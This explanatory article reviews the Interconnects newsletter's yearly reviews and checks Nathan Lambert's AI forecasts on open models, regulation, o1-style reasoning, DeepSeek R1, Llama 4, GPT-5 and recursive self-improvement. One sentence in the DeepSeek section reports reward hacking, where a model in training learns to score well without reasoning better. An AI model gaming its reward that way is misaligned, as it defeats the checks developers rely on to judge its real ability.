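# Interconnects' yearly reviews and predictions for the AI field

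## What the yearly reviews are and how their predictions can be checked

Interconnects is a newsletter about how companies and research groups train and release language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert founded and runs it. Issues come out one to three times a week and include essays, reviews of new models, interviews and surveys of models that anyone can download. By mid-2026 it had more than 70,000 subscribers, about 900 of them paying, according to Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026). Lambert has closed each year since 2023 with a review, and some of these reviews include Lambert's predictions. Most of the years those predictions cover have ended, so readers can compare the predictions with what happened.

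### The people behind the forecasts

Most of the forecasts concern the kind of model that Lambert builds for a living. Lambert joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, in October 2023 after working at Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most downloadable models. At Ai2, Lambert worked on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. That work went into Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that Ai2 published in 2024, and Olmo, Ai2's family of language models. Lambert recounts this in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, published at the beginning of June 2026, and now heads Trillium Labs, a new non-profit devoted to post-training.

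Lambert also advocates for open models, and in August 2025 launched the ATOM Project, which makes the case for American investment in them. Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience* discloses paid advisory work, since June 2026, for Arcee AI, which builds open models, and for Mercor, which supplies AI labs with training data from human experts. Lambert's investments are in index funds only. These ties don't make the forecasts wrong, but Lambert's favorable predictions about open models come from someone who is working to make them come true.

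Florian Brand co-writes the newsletter's coverage of open models with Nathan Lambert. According to Interconnects' *What I've been building*, they track new releases together and wrote the ATOM Report, a 2026 study of who uses which open models. They also record a monthly podcast. Brand works at Prime Intellect, an AI company in the open-model business.

### Three reviews and a separate one for open models

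The first yearly review (Interconnects, 2023), published in the last days of December 2023, has a short section headed "Brief 2024 predictions". The 2024 and 2025 reviews (Interconnects, 2024, 2025) have no such section, though the 2024 review makes some forecasts in passing, for instance that Meta would probably release its Llama 4 models in 2025. Brand and Lambert (2025) published a separate article only on open models on 14 December 2025, the same month as the 2025 review. *2025 Open Models Year in Review* ranks the year's releases and the organisations behind them, and ends with a section headed "Predictions for 2026".

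| Year reviewed | Output | Audience | Forecasts in the yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 55 posts | over 8,000 subscribers | short section under its own heading |
| 2024 | 60 articles | 20,000 subscribers | in passing |
| 2025 | 80 posts | about 3.5 million page views | in passing |

The columns appear to count posts differently. Lambert's 60 articles for 2024 seem to exclude five roundups of open models and ten interviews, which he counts separately in the review, while his 80 posts for 2025 include eleven roundups, four interviews and six talks. Counted the 2025 way, 2024 had about 75 posts, so output grew only slightly. Readership grew much more, from 1.2 million page views in 2024 to about 3.5 million in 2025. Lambert gave no subscriber total for 2025. He wrote only that an audience of below 20,000 had more than doubled in viewership, although he had already put it above 20,000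 in the previous review.

Interconnects' yearly reviews are mostly annotated indexes. They sort the year's posts by theme, with a line or two on what each one covers, and include the most-read pieces, thanks to readers and remarks on how the writing gets done. Predictions are a small part of them. In the audio version of the 2023 review, the predictions section runs from 1:45 to 3:37, less than two minutes of a recording of over thirteen minutes. Of the section's four bullet points, two describe how things stood at the end of 2023, one is largely a hope about scientists and the press, and only one is an explicit prediction about 2024. The paragraph above the bullets adds a few more expectations.

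The open-models review of 2025 is the only other one with a section labeled as predictions, but the list of predictions is behind a paywall. Free readers can see only the heading, a paragraph on how far open models had come, and the start of a sentence about the coming year's talking points.

Lambert published predictions before he began the yearly reviews. Interconnects' *Looking into 2023* (2023), written when the newsletter was just starting, was a stand-alone post of predictions on subjects from self-driving cars to GPT-4. Interconnects had not published a review of 2026 by 6 December 2026, which is unsurprising because the earlier reviews came out in mid-December or later. Its post of 30 November 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026), collects recent lectures and does not review the year.

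### What the terms mean

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. If someone asks it how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, it may produce three more questions about stains, because on many web pages one question follows another. Post-training is everything that happens after this stage, and it turns the base model into one that replies with cleaning instructions.

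Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns from those choices to score answers, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues coined for Tülu 3, the model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, and a program, rather than a person, checks each answer and rewards correct ones. RLVR is central to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The first prominent reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. In distillation, a further technique, developers train one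 model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

Lambert's vocabulary changed over these years. The 2023 review is about RLHF and fine-tuning, and the word "post-training" first appears in the 2024 review. An early remark about RLHF can therefore cover much of what Lambert later called post-training.

The other set of terms describes how much of a model outsiders can access. Customers can use a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, but can't download its weights (or parameters), which are the numbers set during training. An open-weight release lets people download and run the weights and usually train them further, but outsiders can't tell exactly what data the model was trained on. A fully open release adds the training data and the code, so others can train the model from scratch, change one step and see what difference that makes.

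Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is open-weight, and Olmo is fully open. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture given at Harvard, places NVIDIA's Nemotron models between the two because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data. Full openness is rare among the best-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the training data information called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

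In the Harvard lecture, Lambert reserves "open source" for models released with their data and code. The 2024 review uses the phrase much more loosely, for a field in which the main examples are Llama and Mistral, whose makers released the weights but not the training data. A forecast from that year about open-source AI is therefore mostly about open-weight models, and "open model" on its own normally means an open-weight model too.

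The later forecasts use two more terms. The open-closed gap is the distance between the best open models and the best closed ones, usually given in months. Lambert (2026) explained how to calculate it on the newsletter's podcast, *Interconnects*, in December 2026. The gap is the number of months since the release of the latest leading closed model that an open model beats on an index combining many tests. An open model released in December that only just overtakes a closed model from June is six months behind. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors.

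### How to judge a prediction

These reviews weren't written to be scored, so to judge a forecast fairly, a reader has to work out what Lambert or Brand claimed, when it was supposed to happen, what result would have counted against it, and who has checked it. One sentence in the 2023 review shows why these details matter, because half of it passes and half fails.

In the first half, Lambert predicted that 2024 would have "no one dominant open LLM creator" (an LLM is a large language model). The prediction would be false if, by the end of 2024, one company's models drew most of the downloads and most developers who adapt an open model started from one of that company's. Outsiders can check the downloads because Hugging Face publishes the counts. The word "dominant" is still somewhat ambiguous. One company might lead on downloads while another makes the stronger models, so anyone judging the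 prediction fairly has to specify which kind of dominance they mean.

In the second half of the sentence, Lambert predicts that momentum will "synergize with local devices rather than scaling laws", with Apple's products as the example. Scaling laws are the regularities by which models improve as developers use more data and computing power, so the prediction is broadly that open models will develop around phones and laptops more than around sheer size. But Lambert doesn't specify how much momentum to expect or how to measure it. Almost any new model from Apple would seem to confirm the prediction, and it is hard to name an event that would refute it. A reader could sharpen it into a claim about, say, the share of popular open models small enough to run on a laptop, but that would be the reader's prediction and not Lambert's. It is reasonable to report what happened and leave sentences like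 this out of any tally of hits and misses.

The tally also leaves out hopes and plans, such as Lambert's wish, written at the end of 2025, to use more open models in 2026. A forecast in a yearly review normally runs to the end of the next year, so most deadlines are simple. The 2026 forecasts still have a few weeks left, and something that had not happened by early December could still happen.

Choosing a measure for checking a prediction causes more trouble than timing does, as an episode from October 2026 shows. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index that combines many tests into one number. On the podcast of 25 October, Lambert placed Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about fourth on it. Three days later, Lambert wrote about a new version of the index, with different tests, on which eight closed models ranked above the same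 Kimi model. Lambert thought the old version had overrated open models and found the new one defensible, if imperfect. A forecast that open models would "keep up" could have passed on the Sunday and failed by the Wednesday, with no change in the models. A verdict on such a forecast therefore has to name the measure, and it is more reliable if several measures agree.

Lambert publicly revisits old claims, as in the October 2026 post *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Such posts are useful evidence of how Lambert's thinking changed, but they are a weak audit because Lambert decides which claims to revisit and what they meant. The Interconnects reviews lack the stricter record-keeping of *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum site GreaterWrong that files predictions by target date. Its compiler sets an email reminder for the date each prediction falls due and plans to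 return to them every year as they expire.

Readers can check some of the predictions against outside measurements. For example, Mozilla estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months in 2026, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the research group Epoch AI got an average of about four months from its own index of capabilities. Neither figure depends on Lambert's judgement. The launch date and the text of the licence are usually enough to check claims about a particular release. A verdict that a forecast came true deserves less confidence when the only evidence is a later Interconnects post.

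## The reviews of 2023 and 2024 and what followed them

### Who made open models in 2024

At the end of 2023, Lambert expected that no single company would dominate open models in 2024. In the Interconnects review of 2024, Lambert wrote that Meta's Llama models were "aggregating substantial market share" and that open-source AI was collapsing onto fewer players. The field had moved away from the forecast, though perhaps not far enough to refute it. Lambert gave no figure for Llama's share, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen were by then putting heavy pressure on American developers. Open models had also split into size classes, which made it harder to name a single best one. The forecast held up on model quality but looks doubtful on adoption.

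The forecast that momentum would come more from local devices than from scale is too vague to score, but the events of 2024 gave it little support. In June, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, but at the end of December Lambert remarked that users still lacked full access. Meta's biggest open release of the year, Llama 3.1 405B, had 405 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop.

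Lambert next predicted, in the 2023 review, that new open models would keep arriving every week "until the companies need to focus on raising real money". This was broadly right. Models kept arriving, and Lambert started a separate series of roundups to cover them. Money also became a problem, mainly because of the cost of training. Databricks, a data company, spent about $10 million on its open model DBRX, which roughly matched an old closed model. Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, pointed out that companies like Amazon were already spending close to $100 million on single training runs. By the end of the year Lambert thought Databricks had "arguably stopped participating" in open models because of cost, and many other companies had moved to stricter licences. The spending was harder to justify because an open release no longer made a company relevant overnight.

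Some other expectations were much safer. In Interconnects' *It's 2024 and they just want to learn* (2024), Lambert wrote that the year would almost surely bring Llama 3, Google's Gemini Ultra and a new OpenAI model that would not be called GPT-5. All three arrived by the end of May, with OpenAI's model named GPT-4o. Google had already announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so Lambert deserves little credit for the list beyond the guess about the name.

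### Regulation in an election year

The 2023 review mentions regulation only in a parenthesis, where Lambert writes that the coming election would make it "unlikely and polarized". He was more specific in VentureBeat's *AI will make 2024 US elections a hot mess* (2023), telling the journalist Sharon Goldman, "I don't expect AI regulation to come in the US," and giving the election as the reason.

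Congress passed no general AI law in 2024, so the forecast was right at the federal level. The nearest thing to a national rule for the largest models was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. His stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. That objection had nothing to do with the election, so the veto is only limited support for Lambert's forecast.

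Some states did pass AI laws. Colorado enacted one in May on the use of AI in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending, and Newsom signed a California bill that makes developers publish information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August. *A Year of Contending Forces* summarises the annual State of AI Report, in which the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth counted international regulation among the developments that marked the year. Lambert's review of 2024 describes policy as "quickly being enacted to steer AI". His claim in the parenthesis was wrong if it was about the whole world. Given the interview, it is fairer to read it as a claim about the United States, in which case he was right about Congress but wrong about the states.

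### The "open GPT-4" and the shortage of preference data

Lambert also argued that open developers lacked large, good datasets of example answers and of human preferences between answers, as well as strong reward models, the scoring models used in RLHF. He thought this had limited open post-training, "whether or not people want to accept it".

The review promised an article called "Why the open-source GPT4 will be worse than GPT4", which came out on 5 January 2024 under the milder title *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*. In it, Lambert (2024) expected an open model to equal GPT-4's published test scores during the year, and said that doing so by March or April, a year after GPT-4's release, would be "a huge achievement". But Lambert did not think equal scores would make the model equally useful, because open developers were far behind in RLHF and most of their fine-tuning data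 derived from GPT-4 or a similar closed model. Lambert also objected to comparing model weights alone with ChatGPT, a product that combines a model with other systems, such as one that screens its output.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. The forecasting site Metaculus had asked in *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) whether a downloadable model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would exist before 2025, and the question resolved to yes. Lambert's forecast about scores therefore came true, a few months after the earliest date he had considered.

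Lambert's pessimism about the usefulness of open models holds up less well. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4, including Meta. The votes are a fairly close measure of usefulness, although voters also reward style. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1, so Meta had reached OpenAI's level of March 2023 but was still behind OpenAI in December 2024.

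In the January article, Lambert wrote that the computing power available to open developers would grow in step with the graphics chips in people's own machines. This described hobbyists and small labs well enough, but the argument failed because it left out Meta's data centres.

Lambert had also hoped that Meta would publish the code and data behind Llama 3's RLHF. Meta described its methods at length but did not release the preference data. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Lambert still recalled that the Llama 3 report had made the path forward clear and contributed to Tülu 3.

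Lambert spent part of 2024 working on the shortage directly. In March, Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, a test for reward models. Each item contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it gives the better answer a higher score. RewardBench let developers compare reward models cheaply before paying to train a language model against one, though it added no training data for language models.

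In November, Ai2 released Tülu 3, including the data, code and full recipe for post-training a model. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on about a million prompts, continues with training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and ends with RLVR. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was better, so the recipe still partly relied on OpenAI, a dependence Lambert had complained about in January. RLVR avoids the shortage of preference data because it needs neither human preferences nor a reward model, but it works only on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert had also guessed that three people might soon be enough to do RLHF well. The Tülu 3 paper has more than twenty authors, though presumably not all of them were necessary.

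### Working out how OpenAI's reasoning models learned

RLVR also helped Lambert make sense of Q\*, an OpenAI project that Reuters reported on in November 2023. According to Reuters, Q\* could solve school-level mathematics problems given vast computing resources. Within days, Lambert (2023), in *The Q\*, hypothesis*, drew on published research to guess that the method combined tree search with process reward models.

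Lambert had in mind a kind of tree search called tree-of-thoughts, in which a model breaks a problem into steps and writes several candidates for each step. Each candidate can lead to several more, so the attempts form a tree. A scoring rule then selects the promising branches, much as a chess program looks ahead along several lines of play.

A process reward model can supply the scores. An ordinary reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so a proof that goes wrong in its ninth step counts as bad. A process reward model scores each step, which shows that the first eight were fine and that the search should resume from there. OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* reported that step-by-step feedback clearly beat feedback on final answers, and that the best model solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. OpenAI also released 800,000 human labels for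 individual steps.

Lambert supposed that OpenAI had a model write trees of reasoning, used AI to score every step, and trained the model on the results. Scoring so many steps would explain the vast computing resources.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Lambert kept process rewards in his explanation and added a search that ran while the model was answering. At each step, o1 would write several candidates, rate them and continue from a good one. The price was an important clue, because OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output even though Lambert thought the model was no larger than GPT-4o. Parallel branches would explain the extra computing power.

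Lambert discussed the evidence against this at the time. An OpenAI representative had described o1 as a "model" and "not a system". Lambert also noted that a model that only writes forwards is easier to run at scale than one that backtracks. But he suspected that OpenAI's description left something out. He expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than one of ChatGPT, partly because few organisations could afford the training.

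By December, a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush had prompted Lambert to change his position. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that o1 wrote a single long chain of thought. In his account, OpenAI had trained it with a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and did not need a search tree or a score for every step.

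A graph from OpenAI seemed to count against this view. It showed o1's accuracy rising with the computing power spent on each answer, which suggested that OpenAI could directly control the amount of search. Lambert explained that OpenAI could have produced such a graph without that control, by asking the model each question many times, grouping the answers by length, and plotting how often each group was right. The curve would rise if longer answers tended to be better. Lambert also had some evidence for the view from Tülu 3. When the team left RLVR running for longer than was useful, the model started to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" in the middle of its working.

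This view was not yet settled. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap from the same month for reproducing o1, still gave search a crucial role in both training and answering. Lambert also hedged. He thought OpenAI might use other models to find the mistake in a failed chain of reasoning and supply a corrected step, and that process rewards might have helped create the earliest examples.

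### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released R1, with a paper on how it trained the model, on 20 January 2025. The most informative experiment in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concerned a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked solutions to imitate. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, sixteen according to a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Simple rules rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping to the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

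advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the sixteen answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness (1 or 0), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The calculation does not score individual steps.

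During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students. Its answers grew longer, and it began to re-examine its earlier steps without being programmed to.

DeepSeek had tried both parts of Lambert's original guess, process reward models and tree search, and given them up. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Using a learned process reward model also made reward hacking more likely, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning better. Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than chess. When the researchers limited the branching, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions, and they struggled to train a model that could guide it well.

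This strongly supports Lambert's December argument that plain reinforcement learning could be enough. It is weaker evidence about o1, since OpenAI kept its method secret and may have done something else. DeepSeek also warned that its failures with the other methods did not show that they were useless, and it found process reward models helpful for choosing among finished answers.

R1-Zero started from an existing base model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who explains that a good base model may already have the right answer among its most likely guesses, so training only has to move it to the top. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the base model's data could have included text generated by OpenAI's models. The finished R1 also needed more than plain reinforcement learning. DeepSeek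 first trained it on a few thousand worked examples, and later used preference-based reward models for general tasks such as writing.

Lambert expected o1 to be unusually hard to copy, a prediction that held up poorly. R1 appeared about four months after the o1 preview, with open weights and a permissive licence, and scored 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for o1. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Zvi still rated its output "a notch below o1". Lambert took the speed of the replication as proof that the remaining problems were solvable and announced a future post on the "demise" of process reward models and tree search.

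### What Lambert expected of 2025

Lambert wrote the 2024 review shortly before R1 came out. In it he already calls the first o1 reconstruction "now outdated" and expects reasoning models to bring "dramatic changes in 2025". R1 brought such a change within weeks, at a price of $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), the researcher Lewis Tunstall credits R1 with having "kick-started a revolution" as teams extended its methods beyond mathematics and code. Lambert's forecast was right but not daring, since OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, before the review appeared, and Lambert noted that everyone already expected more changes early in the year.

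"Scaling as we know it is ending" was a bolder claim and is harder to judge. If it means that making the base model bigger would no longer bring the usual gains, GPT-4.5 is good evidence for it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Interconnects (2025) describes it as a large, slow model that OpenAI itself saw as a failure. One disappointing model can't establish a general limit, however, and DeepSeek's results suggest that size is still needed. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, but the same base model reached 72.6% when trained on the reasoning of R1, a bigger model. The most defensible reading is that companies were moving their extra computing power towards post-training, which Lambert's review also describes. R1 and GPT-4.5 both fit that reading.

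Lambert's forecast about Llama 4 was the most specific. He expected Meta to release it in 2025, but perhaps to hold back the largest model or attach "license headaches". Both happened. In April, Meta released Scout and Maverick but only previewed the largest model, Behemoth, which was still in training according to the launch statement that Willison reproduced. Meta did not release Behemoth's weights that year.

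The licence restricted use by very large companies and required others to display the Llama name. *Llama does not look good 4 anything* also complains that European companies got no licence at all. Kilo's *Llama 4* (2025) specifies that the exclusion covered multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and that companies based in the EU could still use services that others built with them. Every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so the two accounts largely agree. Meta had applied the same exclusion to its Llama 3.2 vision models in 2024, so Lambert was extrapolating from a visible trend, and he did it well. Kilo suspected that Meta excluded EU companies because of the EU's AI Act.

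Lambert's forecast left out the possibility that Llama 4 would disappoint. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Llama 3 had been meant to make open models competitive and that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that the release "feels entirely lost" and blamed Meta for taking too long to ship it. Meta then fell in the newsletter's rankings of open-model makers, in which DeepSeek's R1 took a leading place.

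Lambert did not foresee that reversal. In the 2024 review, he called the pressure from DeepSeek and Qwen "one of my unexpected stories of 2024" but did not predict whether it would grow. His one concrete expectation there for open models in 2025 concerned Meta. His January 2024 list of models almost certain to arrive that year also included none from Chinese companies. He adjusted quickly once R1 was out. In July 2025 he called for an "American DeepSeek", and 26 of the newsletter's 80 posts that year dealt with Chinese open models.

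## The reviews of 2025: rankings of open models and a forecast of steady progress

### How Brand and Lambert ranked open models

A year after Lambert failed to predict the rise of DeepSeek and Qwen, both topped the newsletter's ranking of open models. Brand and Lambert recalled that at the start of 2025 most people chose an open model only because they needed privacy or wanted to fine-tune it. They thought that by December open models rivalled closed ones on most key benchmarks, although closed models still dominated in real-world use.

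People upload 1,000 to 2,000 models to Hugging Face every day, or 30,000 to 60,000 a month. Brand and Lambert pick roughly 50 of these for their monthly coverage, about 600 a year. Their annual review names thirteen: three winners, five runners-up and five honourable mentions. They gave no scoring formula, but looked for influence on AI in general and on open models in particular. They called picking the best few "a nearly impossible task".

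DeepSeek's R1 ranked first. It showed that a small team could innovate, and DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which puts almost no conditions on use, after releasing its previous model under a more restrictive custom licence. Brand and Lambert credit R1 with leading many other labs, especially Chinese ones, to release their models on similarly open terms. That effect may not last. On Lambert's podcast in December 2026, Brand complained that companies were now switching to licences with revenue conditions, which he said felt like "two steps backwards".

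Qwen 3 is a family of models in many sizes, with versions for images, coding and search, and Brand and Lambert admitted that ranking it against single models might be unfair. They chose it because so many people had made it their default, particularly for multilingual work. Brand and Lambert also noted that academics run many of their experiments on Qwen, which could make results hard to reproduce on other models. Lambert had written in May that reinforcement learning worked on Qwen 2.5 even with random rewards, so a promising result on Qwen may be peculiar to Qwen.

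Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 won for its performance and distinctive writing style. Brand and Lambert also admired Moonshot for working on one line of models at a time. "Influence" here covers different achievements. R1 changed what other labs did, Qwen 3 was very widely used, and people who tried Kimi K2 liked it.

The runners-up were MiniMax M2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 3 and Ai2's Olmo 3. Honourable mentions went to models that lead or redefine a niche, such as NVIDIA's speech-to-text model Parakeet 3.

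Brand and Lambert also sorted 39 organisations into tiers according to what they contributed in 2025.

| Tier | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Frontier | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI |
| Close competitors | Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax |
| Noteworthy | StepFun, Ant Ling, Meituan, Tencent, IBM, NVIDIA, Google, Mistral |
| Specialists | OpenAI, Ai2, Arcee, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Xiaomi and four others |
| On the rise | ByteDance Seed, Baidu, ServiceNow and seven others |
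| Honourable mentions | Meta, Huawei, Cohere and three others |

All five organisations in the top two tiers are Chinese. OpenAI is in the specialist tier, which is for organisations that trained few open models or concentrate on a niche, because it had released only two GPT-OSS models. Meta was "weird to place" because Llama 4 had disappointed and there were many reports that Meta's future models would be closed.

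### Influence compared with downloads

Readers can check the ranking against the download figures in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from January 2026, which covers 1,152 language models released since ChatGPT. In December 2025, Qwen's models had more downloads than those of all the other organisations in the data combined, with DeepSeek second and Meta third. Five small Qwen 3 models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, had more downloads that month than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

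The download data support Qwen's place in the top tier but not Moonshot's. Lambert wrote that the adoption of newer labs such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax tended to look "like a rounding error", and admitted that he had been among those writing so much about them. Meta sits in the bottom tier, yet people still downloaded its ageing Llama models far more than any other Western models. OpenAI was the only new provider in the second half of 2025 that showed signs of shifting the overall totals. Its two models drew about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models, or all of Mistral's.

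Part of the disagreement comes from how Hugging Face counts downloads. It counts any web request to a model's files, which is why Lambert calls the measure "very noisy". An automated test that fetches a small model every time it runs can add hundreds of downloads without adding any users, while a company that downloads Kimi K2 once can serve it to thousands of customers. MiniMax M2 barely shows up in the download data, but Brand and Lambert reported that it was among the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies.

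Model size also affects the rankings. Among large models, two versions of DeepSeek's V3 and two of its R1 easily beat any of Qwen's. Many American start-ups adapt large models for their own products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer model on a large Chinese one. A ranking that gave weight to such uses would move DeepSeek up and might move Moonshot up too, but outsiders can't count these uses. In November 2026 Lambert was still pointing out that the most valuable parts of the open-model economy run on private infrastructure.

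Interconnects also counts the models that developers have fine-tuned from each base model, excluding those with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of these models grew throughout 2025, so this second measure strengthens the case for its lead. Neither measure can settle whether Moonshot deserves to rank above Zhipu, which remains a matter of judgement.

### Reasons for caution about the ranking

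Lambert worked at Ai2 when he and Brand praised its Olmo 3, and they disclose this in the entry. They praised it mainly because Ai2 released the data, code, weights and training logs, which a sceptic can verify. They also placed Ai2 only in the specialist tier, so there is little sign that Lambert's job distorted the result.

His campaigning is harder to assess. The download figures come from the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, which grew out of his call for an "American DeepSeek". Interconnects' *The State of Open Models* (2025), an October talk, describes China taking the lead and then turns to a section called "What we should do".

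Lambert's advocacy gives him a reason to overrate American models, but also a reason to emphasize how far behind they are, since that is the argument for funding them. If the tiers are biased, they more likely underrate American models. Still, the evidence for China's lead doesn't depend on his judgment. He wrote in January that Chinese open models had been the smartest on most benchmarks for over a year, and cited Artificial Analysis, whose index put GPT-OSS 120B slightly behind MiniMax M2.

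After publishing the tier list, Brand and Lambert added Cohere, ServiceNow, Motif Technologies and TNG Group to its two lowest tiers and disclosed the change in a note. Those tiers are therefore not an exact record of what they thought on 14 December.

A mid-December ranking also misses models released in the last two weeks of the year. *Latest open artifacts (#17)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a roundup from 5 January, reported that NVIDIA had released the first of its Nemotron 3 models just after the tier list appeared, and that Xiaomi, one of the specialists, had "surprised everyone" with a 309-billion-parameter model. Both companies might have ranked higher if Brand and Lambert had waited until New Year.

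### Why Lambert expected steady progress

The newsletter's own review of 2025 names its essays on reasoning and reinforcement learning as the year's highlight, despite its many posts on Chinese models. The subject was well chosen, judging by estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Lambert later showed an audience at Cornell. They cover how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. The share for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, fell from 67% at the start of 2024 to an estimated 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

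The review's broadest forecast appears in its list of most-read posts, where Lambert wrote that GPT-5 "confirms my worldview of slow, consistent progress over the next few years". He had been more cautious when OpenAI released the model in August. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* forecasts only 6 to 18 months ahead, to between February 2026 and February 2027.

Lambert started from GPT-5's test results, which put it first on both the Artificial Analysis index and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) but showed a solid improvement rather than a leap. The model was also cheap, and Lambert took the falling price of good models as a sign that companies could no longer get much stronger systems simply by making them bigger. GPT-4.5 had already shown him how little customers gained from size alone. He expected further progress to come from many small improvements in performance, price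 and product design. Benchmark scores would rise more slowly, but products would keep improving because companies hadn't yet made full use of their models' existing abilities. He didn't expect progress to stop, but thought GPT-5 left arguments for an exponential take-off "very strained".

Other observers agreed about how big a step GPT-5 was. Wildeford found in *GPT-5* that the model fell almost exactly on existing trends. Zvi, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, also thought OpenAI had overhyped it, but worried that the botched launch would mislead officials in Washington into thinking progress had stalled.

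Two parts of Lambert's argument are weak. First, GPT-5's modest gains don't show how good a model could be without cost limits, because, as Lambert explained, OpenAI needed a model cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people. Second, by October 2026 Lambert was writing that open-ended tasks at the frontier often require a large model.

The other weakness is that one of the trends GPT-5 matched is already exponential. That trend comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a person. That length has been doubling at fairly regular intervals. GPT-5's match with the trend is therefore evidence against a sudden jump, but not against exponential growth.

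### Lossy self-improvement

In March 2026 Lambert extended the argument to recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an intelligence explosion requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement is larger than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert agreed that models were becoming central to AI development, but he expected friction to undermine all three conditions and called the result "lossy self-improvement".

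Lambert thought much of the friction came from AI being able to automate only narrow research. An AI agent can already lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without spoiling what the model already does well. Lambert estimated that over 90% of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalled that AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

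Adding more agents brings diminishing returns as well. Lambert pictured a researcher who gains a great deal from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but can't think of 300 useful tasks every day. He compared this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. If p is 90%, ten agents make the work about 5.3 times faster and a thousand make it about 9.9 times faster. More agents can't push the speedup past ten times, because the remaining tenth of the work still takes the same amount of time. In AI research, Lambert expected the part that can't run in parallel to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

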